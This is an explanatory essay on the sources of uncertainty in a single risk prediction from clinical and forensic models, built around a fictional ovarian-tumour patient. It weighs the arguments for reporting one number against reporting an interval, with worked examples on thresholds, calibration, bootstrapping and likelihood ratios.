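# Uncertainty in a single AI prediction: where it comes from and how to report it when the stakes are high

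## What a single prediction says and what can be uncertain about it

A risk prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes recorded facts about a person and returns the probability of some event. Doctors use such models to estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant, and courts use them to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Developers build the models from past cases with known outcomes, using classical regression or, increasingly, machine learning, and mostly judge them by their average performance over many people. Each person, however, gets a single number. Even if the model has an excellent average record, that number could have been quite different if the developers had drawn other patients, made other reasonable choices or worked in another hospital. Researchers who study uncertainty in individual predictions examine how much the number could have changed,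 why, and what people should be told about it.

### A risk of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.10

Anna, a fictional patient, is 47 and has a tumour on one ovary. Ultrasound shows a tumour 72 mm across with a solid part 12 mm across. A blood test finds a raised level of CA125, a protein that is often high in women with ovarian cancer. A model combines these findings with her age and a few other facts, and returns a 0.20 risk that the tumour is malignant.

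Anna's figures are invented, but gynaecologists routinely make the decision she faces. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes how they use a real model of this kind, ADNEX. It estimates the probability of malignancy before surgery, which helps them choose between conservative and more advanced surgery, or decide whether to refer a woman to an oncology centre. Mistakes in either direction can harm patients. *Diagnostic Performance of Ultrasonography-Based Risk Models* reports that women with suspected cancer do better when specialist cancer surgeons operate, while surgery for benign tumours has complication rates of 3% to 15%.

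A decision threshold is the probability at or above which the doctor takes the action. For Anna the action is specialist surgery and the threshold is 0.10, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues say experts often recommend. The threshold depends on how one weighs harms against benefits. Let B be the benefit of specialist surgery to a woman whose tumour is malignant, H the harm to a woman whose tumour is benign, and p the probability of malignancy. Surgery is worth it on average when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, so the break-even threshold t satisfies t / (1 − t) = H / B. If the benefit is nine times the harm, t is 0.10, and doctors accept up to nine unneeded operations for each one that treats a cancer. With that ratio, Anna's probability of 0.20 gives an expected benefit of 1.8 and an expected harm of 0.8, both in units of H. At a probability of 0.05, the expected benefit would be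 0.45 and the expected harm 0.95, so specialist surgery would not be advised.

Other people weigh the harms differently. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues report discussions in which clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 0.05 to 0.40. *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*, a Danish study of routine care, found that 0.15 gave the best balance for referral from non-specialist hospitals. Anna would be referred to a specialist at a threshold of 0.15 but not at 0.40. This disagreement is about values, so it would remain even if everyone were certain that her risk was 0.20.

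Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define an estimated risk as the probability of the event in the subgroup of people with the same predictor values. Anna's estimate of 0.20 therefore means that about 20 of 100 women with her age, tumour size, CA125 level and other recorded findings have a malignant tumour. The estimate does not reflect anything the developers left out of the model, and with a different list of findings she would belong to a different group with a different frequency (philosophers call this the reference class problem). An estimate of 0.20 is also not a prediction that she has cancer, since about 80 of those 100 women do not. Women with cancer can be a minority even among all those above a threshold. In the British clinics studied in *Mixed-methods evaluation of the implementation of IOTA-ADNEX ultrasound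 triage*, the high-risk group consisted mainly of women with an estimate of at least 0.10, and 12 of its 45 members had a borderline or malignant tumour.

### Whether she has cancer, and whether 0.20 is right

Anna can be unsure about both her own outcome and the prediction itself. Even if 0.20 is exactly the right frequency for women like her, she does not know whether she is one of the 20 in every 100 or one of the other 80. The technical literature calls this outcome uncertainty aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice. She may also have epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the 0.20 itself, because the people who built the model had limited knowledge.

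Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with someone about to toss a coin, who cannot tell whether it will land heads or tails, and someone who knows no Swahili, who cannot tell whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Both may put the odds at even, but the second person can look the word up in a dictionary, while the first has to wait for the toss. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as her best guess with little data behind it. Anna's 0.20 could likewise be well supported or a best guess, and the number alone doesn't show which.

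The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what someone has chosen to record. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines outcome uncertainty as the variance of the outcome among people with the same recorded features. For a yes-or-no outcome this is p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 for Anna. Suppose a new blood marker divides women like her into two equal halves, one with no risk and the other with a risk of 0.40. The variance is 0 in the first half and 0.24 in the second, an average of 0.12. The remaining 0.04 is the variance between the halves, since each half's risk is 0.20 from the old estimate and 0.20 squared is 0.04. That 0.04 counted as chance before the marker existed, but afterwards it counts as something the old model's developers did not know. The outcome also becomes less certain for women in the 0.40 half,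 whose variance rises from 0.16 to 0.24. Gruber and colleagues derive both effects in general form and conclude that the distinction holds only relative to a given model and a given set of data. It is still usable for Anna as long as the list of recorded findings stays fixed.

### Where the doubt about 0.20 comes from

Barreñada and colleagues, who trained 59,400 models to see how far such estimates vary, divide epistemic uncertainty into three components.

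Estimation uncertainty comes from training on a finite sample, and more data of the same kind reduces it. Suppose the developers trained Anna's model on 400 patients from the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Another 400 patients from the same hospital would have included, by chance, a few more or fewer cancers among women with small solid parts and raised CA125, and the same procedure would have produced slightly different weights and a different prediction for her. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) express this uncertainty as an "effective sample size", which is the number of patients just like her whose simple average would be as precise as the model's estimate. If the effective sample size for Anna's 0.20 is 16, its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.10, the square root of 0.16 / 16. If it is 64, the standard error is 0.05.

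Model-choice uncertainty (Barreñada and colleagues write "model uncertainty") comes from developers' choices of model type, inputs and settings. For tumour size, one team may assume that each extra centimetre multiplies the odds of cancer by the same factor. Another may fit a curve, so that the effect can level off in large tumours. A third may use a random forest, which averages many decision trees and assumes no particular shape for the effect. Some teams split size at the median, which was 71 mm in the Leuven data, so Anna's 72 mm tumour would count the same as one of 410 mm. Statisticians discourage this split, but Barreñada and colleagues list it among the practices that persist. They also treat the researcher's knowledge and preferences as a source of variation in all the components.

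Applicability uncertainty arises when doctors use a model where measurements or populations differ from those in its training data. Earlier accounts often left it out. For example, Hüllermeier and Waegeman split epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about the type of model and uncertainty from fitting it. Gruber and colleagues object that this split ignores how people collect data and what changes after training. Barreñada and colleagues divide applicability uncertainty into two parts.

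One part concerns measurement. The models in their study use the proportion of solid tissue in the tumour, which a clinic can calculate from diameters or volumes. The solid part of Anna's tumour is a sixth of the tumour's diameter, or 0.17. By volume, if the two have the same shape, it is a sixth cubed, or 0.005. Both figures are correct, but a model trained on diameters will treat the second as a tumour with almost no solid tissue. In a plain logistic regression that Barreñada and colleagues fitted to the Leuven patients, raising the solid proportion from 0 to 1 adds 2.26 to the log odds. With that weight, switching to volumes would by itself lower Anna's risk from 0.20 to about 0.15. Missing values cause similar problems. CA125 was missing from 31% of the records from Leuven, 18% of those from Malmö in Sweden and 53% of those from Rome, and developers have to fill such gaps by some rule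 or exclude the patients. Laboratory kits also differ, as Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration*, and so do two examiners' readings of the same ultrasound feature.

The other part is the population. In the same study, 37% of patients in Leuven had a malignant tumour, compared with 23% in Malmö and 51% in Rome. If Anna's findings carry the same weight as evidence everywhere and only the starting odds change, a correct 0.20 in Leuven becomes about 0.11 in Malmö and 0.31 in Rome. In *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)*, 7% of the women had ovarian cancer, and the same arithmetic gives about 0.03, well under the threshold. This assumption is too simple, because hospitals also differ in which women they receive and in how strongly each finding is associated with cancer. Developers can account for some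 of the difference by including the type of centre as an input, as ADNEX does, according to the *ESGO/ISUOG/IOTA/ESGE Consensus Statement on preoperative diagnosis of ovarian tumours*. But Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues warn that a model's inputs will often not explain all of the variation between places.

### Good for the group, different for the member

The usual tests of a model, which measure discrimination and calibration, may show none of this. Discrimination is the extent to which people with the event receive higher estimates than people without it. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the rank order of the estimates. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the 894 women whose data Van Calster,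 Collins and colleagues analyse. They note that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, although no estimate could then exceed 0.01 and no woman would reach a threshold of 0.10.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies in a group. Among patients with an estimate of 0.10, for example, about 10 in 100 should have the event. Decisions based on a threshold depend heavily on calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year heart disease risk with nearly the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At a treatment threshold of 0.20, QRISK2-2011, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

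Good calibration still describes groups. The table below describes 400 imaginary women, of whom 80 have cancer. Model A uses only solid tissue and Model B uses only CA125. Anna belongs in the second row.

| Recorded findings | Women | With cancer | Observed frequency | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little solid tissue, low CA125 | 180 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Little solid tissue, high CA125 (Anna) | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
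| Much solid tissue, low CA125 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Much solid tissue, high CA125 | 180 | 66 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Model A assigns 0.05 to 200 women, of whom 10 (5%) have cancer, and 0.35 to the other 200, of whom 70 (35%) have cancer. The counts for Model B are identical. Both models are calibrated at each value they produce, and both have an AUROC of 0.73. Yet one model gives Anna a risk of 0.05 and the other gives her 0.35, on opposite sides of the threshold. This is possible because the risk among people with the same *prediction* can differ from the risk among people with the same *predictors*, a distinction that *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* draws. Cancer is present in 5% of the women to whom Model A assigns 0.05, but in 20% of women with Anna's two findings. A model has strong calibration if its predictions match the frequency of cancer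 for every combination of findings. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call this a utopian goal, since real data rarely contain enough patients with each combination to check.

Real models behave the same way. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, describes how Lemeshow and colleagues compared two models that predict death in intensive care, using 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their estimates differed by 0.01 on average, but for 19.8% of the patients they differed by more than 0.20. One model used 12 risk factors and the other used 13, and they had three in common.

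### Why people disagree about what to report

Much of the disagreement depends on what can still happen after the prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an argument common among Bayesian statisticians that someone who must decide now can act on the single probability, whether the doubt behind it comes from chance or ignorance. If Anna's surgeon has to choose today, it is enough to know that 0.20 is above the 0.10 threshold. If an expert can repeat the ultrasound next week, the surgeon has much more reason to wait when the 0.20 is shaky than when it is firm.

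Those who want more than one number differ over what to add. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue for presenting the uncertainty around each estimate. The familiar way to do this is with an interval. Barreñada and colleagues reply that the usual interval covers only estimation uncertainty, because it holds the modelling choices, the measurements and the population fixed. Stern wants users to know that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that nobody can measure an individual's probability, but they would try to resolve the conflict. Where two models disagree substantially about many people, they argue, data can show that at least one is wrong and help to improve it. In the table, a model with both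 findings would give Anna 0.20. Gruber and colleagues mention another option, a system that withholds its prediction when the uncertainty is too great.

Barreñada and colleagues don't think individual uncertainty rules out using a model. They consider it sufficient that decisions based on the model leave patients better off on average, even when an equally useful model would recommend the opposite for the same woman. But they want the doctor to consider the uncertainty when discussing the options with her. Stern is more sceptical. He thinks such disagreement between models weakens the clinical case for individual risk estimates, though not the economic case for using them to allocate resources.

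## The case for reporting one number

Most risk models return a single estimate without showing how uncertain it is. Of two online calculators for patients with traumatic brain injury, CRASH shows an interval around its estimate and IMPACT does not. In the 2023 preprint *Effective sample size*, Thomassen and colleagues found no guideline on whether doctors should communicate this uncertainty. Riley and colleagues want models to report it. For the opposing view, they cite Michael Kattan's 2011 note "Doc, what are my chances?" and a later textbook by Thomas Gerds and Kattan.

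One practical objection to intervals is that they give patients a second uncertainty to deal with. When Anna hears that 20 of 100 women like her have cancer, she already learns that nobody knows whether she is one of the 20. With an interval, she also learns that the 20 might really be 5 or 35. Riley and colleagues concede that this may often complicate the consultation unnecessarily. Decision theory provides a stronger objection, which would hold even if every patient understood both uncertainties.

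### Why only the average matters

Anna's threshold is based on the benefit of a needed operation being 9 times the harm of an unneeded one. If that harm is 1 unit, the average gain from operating is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, where p is the probability that she needs the operation. At her probability of 0.20, the average gain is 1 unit.

Now suppose p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The expected gain from operating is then −0.5 or 2.5 units, which averages to 1, as before. Because the gain, 10p − 1, is linear in p, its average depends only on the average of p and not on how widely the plausible values are spread. For example, suppose that half of 200 women have a risk of 0.05 and half have a risk of 0.35. About 5 women in the first half and 35 in the second have cancer, for a total of 40, the same as if all 200 had a risk of 0.20. Operating on everyone gains 360 units and loses 160,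 so the net gain is 1 unit per woman in both cases.

An interval from 0.05 to 0.35 therefore gives the surgeon no reason to change today's decision, even though the threshold lies inside it. Relying on the interval could even lead her to a worse decision. If she did not operate because the lower end was below 0.10, she would forgo an average of 1 unit per patient. If she operated on a woman with an average risk of 0.06 because the upper end reached 0.15, she would lose 0.4 units.

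### One person, many groups

Another argument against intervals is that an individual has no risk of her own for an interval to cover. Stern takes this view of patients, except where a disease follows simple genetic inheritance. His reason is the reference class problem, which John Venn identified in 1866. A patient belongs to many groups, and the frequency of a disease can differ between them. Adding more risk factors to a model does not solve the problem, because it only creates more groups.

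The 400 imaginary women in the earlier table illustrate this problem for intervals. Of the 200 with little solid tissue, 10 had cancer, and of the 200 with high CA125, 70 did. Anna belongs to both groups. If the 400 are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true frequency in 95% of samples) is about 0.03 to 0.09 for the women with little solid tissue and 0.29 to 0.42 for those with high CA125. Both intervals can be right even though they do not overlap. A sample ten times as large would narrow them but would not bring them closer together. For the 20 women with both findings, 4 of whom had cancer, the interval is 0.08 to 0.42.

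This is a good reason not to present any of these intervals as limits on Anna's personal risk, but it doesn't support reporting one number instead. If Anna has no individual risk, then 0.20 isn't her individual risk either. Stern concludes that doctors should not report a model's output as the patient's true risk or rely on it alone. He prefers Alvan Feinstein's proposal to use clinically important subgroups, for example by treating hypertension mainly on the basis of measured blood pressure. Someone who wants to use a model can choose a fixed list of findings. The frequency of cancer among all women with those findings is then a definite quantity that nobody knows exactly, so an interval around an estimate of it makes sense.

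### Which single number

If only the average of p matters, the number to report is that average, which may differ from a model's usual output. A logistic regression adds up weighted findings to get the log odds, then converts the total into a probability. Developers normally use their best estimate of each weight and ignore its uncertainty. Because the conversion follows a curve, the middle value on the log-odds scale need not give the average probability. For Anna, the midpoint between the log odds for 0.05 and 0.35 converts to a risk of 0.14, while the average of the two risks is 0.20. Under the 0.15 threshold from the Danish study, she would stay at the local hospital if her reported risk were 0.14 but go to a specialist if it were 0.20.

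Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted logistic equation estimates his risk at 0.051, so he should have the biopsy. They also derive a distribution of risks for him by bootstrapping, or refitting the model to many resampled versions of its data. The mean of that distribution is 0.047, which is below his threshold, so by this estimate he should not have the biopsy.

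Which advice he follows makes little difference. His threshold implies that finding a cancer is worth 19 times the harm of an unneeded biopsy, so his expected gain from a biopsy is 20p − 1 in units of that harm. That gain is 0.02 at a risk of 0.051 and −0.06 at 0.047. Riley and colleagues, using their own utility scale, put the average difference at −0.11. They add that a reversal like this is most likely when the estimate is close to the threshold and the distribution is heavily skewed.

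It is also not clear that 0.047 is the better estimate. Averaging over the curve alone would raise a low risk, as it does for Anna, but this man's risk fell. The median of his distribution is 0.043, so more than half of the refitted models gave him a lower risk than the original equation did. One possible reason is that the fitting procedure tends to underestimate risk for men like him. The standard bootstrap correction assumes that the original estimate falls below the true risk by about as much as the refitted estimates, on average, fall below the original. That gap is 0.004, so the corrected figure would be about 0.055, and he would have the biopsy after all. Riley and colleagues do show that the single number depends on how the developers handle the uncertainty, but a defender of single numbers can accept that, because software could do the averaging and display only the result.

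### When another test is possible

The derivation also assumes that the surgeon must decide with the information she has. Suppose she can find out whether Anna's p is 0.05 or 0.35. If it is 0.05, she does not operate, and the gain is 0 instead of −0.5. If it is 0.35, she operates and the gain is 2.5. The average gain is now 1.25 units, compared with 1 unit when she had to operate without knowing. Decision theorists call the difference of 0.25 units the value of information. Finding out is worthwhile if it harms Anna less than a quarter as much as an unneeded operation would. The surgeon might need a repeat ultrasound if the doubt comes from the measurements, or a larger study if it comes from the sample. A perfect test for cancer would be worth 0.8 units, because she would then operate only on the 20% of women with cancer, who gain 9 units each, for an average of 1.8.

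The surgeon cannot learn any of this from 0.20 alone. If p were certainly 0.20, she would gain nothing by learning more about it. She would also gain nothing if p could be either 0.15 or 0.25, because she would operate in both cases. So the spread matters for the next step only when it crosses the threshold. Riley and colleagues describe two men with the same estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.005 and the same interval, 0.001 to 0.10. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might decide that even 0.10 is low enough to forgo a biopsy, and so not need a more precise estimate. A healthy man of 40 might want more information before deciding.

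This value can't be worked out from the two ends of an interval either. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that Anna's p is 0.05, and every other plausible value is above the threshold, finding out is worth 0.05 units instead of 0.25, although the interval may look the same. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the distribution falls on each side of the threshold, and say that a 60% to 40% split might justify seeking more information. The value also depends on how far p might be from the threshold. Suppose the average favours surgery, but there is a 40% chance that p is below 0.10. Finding out is worth 0.04 units if p would be 0.09 in that case, and 0.36 if it would be 0.01.

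Defenders of the single number can accept all of this. Vickers and colleagues, quoted by Riley and colleagues, argue that people can use decision analysis to choose what to do now, while their confidence in that choice bears on whether they need more research. But when Anna's surgeon is free to wait, a tool that reports only the average omits the information she needs to decide whether waiting is worthwhile.

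### Dislike of the unknown, and errors that many patients share

Some people dislike an unknown probability in itself, which economists call ambiguity aversion. If offered a prize for drawing a red ball, they prefer an urn with exactly 20 red balls in 100 to one with an unknown number between 5 and 35. They still prefer the first urn when the prize is for a ball that isn't red. No single probability of red in the second urn can explain both choices. Many decision theorists regard this as a mistake, but the surgery is Anna's decision. If she cares how well supported the 0.20 is, the single number leaves out something she wants to know.

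It is less clear how she should use the range, because two cautious rules give opposite advice. If she picks the option with the better worst case, she declines, because at a p of 0.05 surgery is 0.5 units worse on average than no surgery. If she instead limits how much she could lose by choosing wrongly, she accepts, because she would lose 2.5 units on average by declining if p is 0.35, but only 0.5 by accepting if p is 0.05.

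A hospital has a different reason to care about the spread. Chance differences between patients mostly cancel out over many cases, but an error in the model can affect all of them in the same direction. Among 200 women with an estimate of 0.20, the number with cancer will usually be between about 29 and 51 if the estimate is right. If the true figure is 0.05 for all of them, about 10 will have cancer, and operating on everyone will lose about 100 units. If it is 0.35, about 70 will have cancer, and operating on everyone will gain about 500. The average is still a gain of 200 units, so a manager who cares only about averages would go ahead. One who has to plan operating time, or answer for a year in which 190 of 200 women had unneeded specialist surgery, may decide against it. The value of information also grows when many patients share an error. A single study that established the true figure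 for all 200 women would be worth 50 units.

### One likelihood ratio or a range

Forensic scientists have a similar dispute about the likelihood ratio they give to courts. This is the probability of the evidence if the prosecution's claim is true, divided by its probability if the defence's claim is true. The odds of the prosecution's claim before the evidence, multiplied by this ratio, give the odds after it. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) illustrates this with two urns, one holding 99 red balls and 1 green, the other 99 green and 1 red. If someone draws a red ball from an unidentified urn, the likelihood ratio in favour of the mostly red urn is 99.

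In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue that an expert should give the court one value and no interval. They regard a probability as a measure of a person's belief, which the person can find by comparing bets until two look equally good, and this procedure gives a single number. An expert can properly have a distribution over the share of a population with a certain DNA profile, because that share exists whether or not anyone knows it. But putting a distribution on the expert's own probability would, they say, lead to an infinite regress.

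Their formula for a DNA match shows how the single value includes the uncertainty. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that an unrelated person would match. Suppose a database contains 100 people, none of whom has the profile, and the expert starts by treating every possible population share as equally plausible. The formula also counts the suspect's own profile, which gives a match probability of 2/103 and a likelihood ratio of about 52. With 1,000 people in the database and still no match, the ratio is about 502, so the single value already treats the evidence as weaker when the database is smaller. An interval for the 100-person database would run from about 19 to 420, but Taroni and colleagues object that a juror cannot multiply prior odds by a range. They also consider reporting only the lower limit arbitrary.

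They also write that the true value of the ratio is unknown, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that there is nothing to estimate. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) shares their framework, accepting the likelihood ratio as the best way to evaluate forensic evidence, but disagrees with them about reporting uncertainty in its value. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016), in *Rejoinder*, answer that the denominator of the ratio itself expresses uncertainty. Taylor and Balding, in *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?*, report that courts increasingly ask for error rates and intervals, but argue against adding such a measure to a likelihood ratio.

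Under Bayes' rule, a juror uses her own likelihood ratio, and Lund and Iyer, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, see no basis in decision theory for her to adopt an expert's. She needs to know how much the expert's figure depends on his choices before she relies on it. They propose that experts list sets of assumptions, from restrictive to permissive, and report the range of ratios that each set allows.

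Lund and Iyer tried this on a standard example with glass, where an analyst compares ten fragments from a broken window with five found on a suspect. Earlier authors had assumed that measurements within one pane follow a normal distribution. Lund and Iyer tested this assumption with 49 measurements from a single window and found that many other distributions fit the data acceptably, and that the choice of distribution substantially changed the ratio. In a second example, they used software to compare simulated fingerprints. The highest similarity score in 100,000 comparisons of different fingers was 36. At scores of 37 and 38, the data were consistent with arbitrarily large ratios.

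Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call it a straw man to say that jurors are asked to adopt the expert's likelihood ratio. They say jurors hear the expert explain and defend the ratio under cross-examination, and then accept, reject or modify it. They deny that a likelihood ratio has a true value, but they agree that testing its sensitivity to assumptions is good practice. They add that varying the statistical model for one set of data, as Lund and Iyer did, often captures only a small part of the possible variation. Both sides therefore want the court to hear how much the ratio depends on the expert's choices, but they disagree about whether that information belongs in the reported number or in the testimony around it. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken continue the argument for a single value in *In defence of subjectivity*, a comment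 on a 2026 article by Anne Ruth Mackor, where the expert again supplies the ratio and the court supplies the prior odds.

A surgeon can't cross-examine a risk calculator, so she is unlikely to learn whatever its developers leave off the screen. This matters most when she has evidence of her own. Suppose her hospital's records show that one of the last 32 women with exactly Anna's findings had cancer, and that the model's developers drew their patients from a similar population. If the model's 0.20 has an effective sample size of 16, it counts as 3.2 cancers in 16 women. Pooling that with the hospital's records gives 4.2 in 48, or 0.09, and Anna should not have specialist surgery. If the effective sample size is 64, the pooled figure is 13.8 in 96, or 0.14, and she should. The model reports 0.20 in both cases. That is enough for a surgeon with no other evidence, but one with her own records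 also needs the effective sample size to know how much weight to give the model's estimate.

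## The case for an interval around each prediction

Hospitals, regulators and patients may also want to know how uncertain a predicted risk of 0.20 is, even if they have no other evidence to combine with it. Riley and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty of every clinical prediction model's estimates, even when a single number is meant to guide the decision. This is usually done with a 95% uncertainty interval, a range of risks reasonably compatible with the data used to build the model. If Anna's predicted risk of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.10, her interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.46.

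### Five reasons and a limit

Riley and colleagues' most basic reason is that an interval shows how much an estimate depends on the particular sample of patients. Medical researchers already expect an interval around a drug's effect in a trial, and a patient's risk is an estimate too. Intervals would also help organisations decide whether to adopt a model or get more evidence first. Reviewers and regulators could use intervals to judge a model's quality. Riley and colleagues want both groups to flag a model as being at high risk of bias if its estimates are very uncertain, especially if nobody has tested it well in new patients.

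Their fourth reason is fairness. Estimates are less certain for people with unusual combinations of findings, and a single number doesn't show this. In *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) calculated how wide the intervals would be for a model of acute kidney injury trained on 795 intensive care patients. The average width was 0.13 for White patients, 0.24 for Black patients, 0.29 for Hispanic patients and 0.35 for Asian patients.

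The last reason is that patients may ask how sure the doctor is. In discussions for STANDING Together, an initiative on diversity in health data, patient groups generally wanted to hear about the uncertainty in predictions about them. A group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, thought doctors should include intervals when they explain treatment choices. One member recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered whether an interval around that figure might have led to different treatment. They accepted that some families would not want to know, or would have only one treatment available. These discussions don't show how many patients want intervals.

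Riley and colleagues propose calculating the uncertainty for every prediction and letting the doctor decide, with the patient, whether to discuss it, rather than showing intervals to every patient by default. They cite the International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which advises caution because people may find this kind of uncertainty distressing and hard to understand. Four of their five reasons for calculating intervals would still apply if patients never saw them.

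### From the model's weights to a range

For a logistic regression, the calculation starts with the covariance matrix, which the fitting software produces along with the weights. This table contains the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the errors in the two weights vary together. With a single finding x, the log odds are a + bx, and their variance is Var(a) + x² × Var(b) + 2x × Cov(a, b). With more findings, the sum has a similar term for each weight and each pair. Because this variance depends on the patient's findings, two people with the same estimated risk can have intervals of different widths.

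The square root of this variance is the standard error of the log odds. Near a probability p, a small change in the log odds changes the probability by about p × (1 − p) times as much. Anna's risk is 0.20, so her standard error of 0.10 on the probability scale corresponds to 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.80), or 0.625, on the log-odds scale. Her log odds are −1.39, and 1.96 standard errors either side of that are −2.61 and −0.16, which convert back to probabilities of 0.07 and 0.46. Adding and subtracting 0.196 on the probability scale would give 0.004 to 0.396, and for a smaller risk the lower end could fall below zero. With a standard error of 0.05, Anna's interval calculated from the log odds would be 0.12 to 0.32, entirely above the 0.10 threshold.

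*Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) treats an interval entirely on one side of the threshold as support for a definite decision, and one that spans the threshold as ambiguous. Anna's wider interval is ambiguous, but if her log odds follow a normal distribution, only about 10% of the distribution lies below a risk of 0.10.

### Refitting the model, or updating a prior

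Bootstrapping gives an interval without a formula. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*. If the original sample had 400 patients, the developers draw 400 from it at random with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They repeat the entire development process on this new sample and record the new model's estimate for Anna. They do this at least 200 times, drawing a new sample each time, then discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of her estimates. The range of the remaining estimates is her interval.

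This works for any type of model, and it can include steps that the covariance matrix leaves out. For example, if the developers let software select the predictors, it may keep CA125 in some samples and drop it in others. Anna's estimates will then vary more than one would expect from the weights of the final model.

Riley and colleagues tried the method on data from 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They fitted the same kind of logistic regression, with eight candidate predictors, once to all the patients and once to a random 500, of whom 35 died. The AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, was slightly higher for the small sample (0.82) than for the large one (0.80). But for patients with an estimated risk of 0.20, the refitted models' estimates ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 with the large sample and from about 0 to 0.80 with the small one. In a *BMJ*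 analysis of the same data by Riley and colleagues, a model trained on 500 people gave one patient an estimated risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58.

A calibration check can also miss uncertainty in individual predictions. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* reports intervals spanning nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 for some individuals at a sample size of 456, even though the calibration curves already looked quite stable.

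Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each possible set of weights is before the developers see the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution. Software can draw thousands of sets of weights from the posterior and calculate Anna's risk with each. The middle 95% of those risks is called a credible interval. For the 20 imaginary women who share Anna's two findings, a prior that treats every frequency as equally plausible gives the same range as the earlier confidence interval, to two decimal places. Unlike the confidence interval, the credible interval can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the frequency, provided one accepts the prior and the model. Fanconi and colleagues, whose work Riley and colleagues describe, used this approach to predict which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy.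 They suggested getting more information before classifying anyone whose interval included the threshold of 0.20.

### How narrow is narrow enough

How narrow an interval needs to be depends on the decision. The CRASH calculator gives a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. That interval is more than 0.20 wide, but every value in it means a high risk. Some doctors prescribe statins at a ten-year heart disease risk of 0.10. For that decision, an interval from 0.30 to 0.95 might be acceptable, while a narrower one from 0.05 to 0.30 might not be, because it includes risks below 0.10.

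Riley and colleagues use a planned study of foot ulcers in people with diabetes to show what this means for sample size. The existing model has three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and an earlier ulcer or amputation. Population-level criteria require at least 453 participants. With that many, a person with all three findings would have a predicted risk of 0.49, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.70. Making everyone's interval no wider than 0.10 would take 9,126 participants. But if doctors start preventive treatment at a risk of 0.06, they would treat this person at any risk in the interval, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 participants adequate. For a threshold of 0.20, they suggest about 1,224, mainly because the intervals for people with a risk of 0.13 would otherwise overlap the threshold too much.

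### Bands around a calibration curve

Doctors often have only a published equation or a web calculator, without the covariance matrix or the refitted models. Researchers who test such a model on new patients can still plot the observed frequency of the event against the estimated risk, fit a smooth curve, and draw a confidence band around it. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. At an estimated risk of 0.80, the band runs from 0.78 to 1.00, but at 0.20 it runs from about 0.25 to 0.45, which excludes the estimate. This could be chance, or the model may underestimate risk in the new population, an error that an interval from the development data would not reveal.

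The drawback is that the band describes everyone with the same estimated risk, whatever their findings. Among the imaginary women given a risk of 0.05 by Model A, a band could be correct for the whole group and still not contain 0.20, the frequency among women with both of Anna's findings. Researchers can draw separate curves for subgroups, but each curve is then based on fewer patients, so its band is wider.

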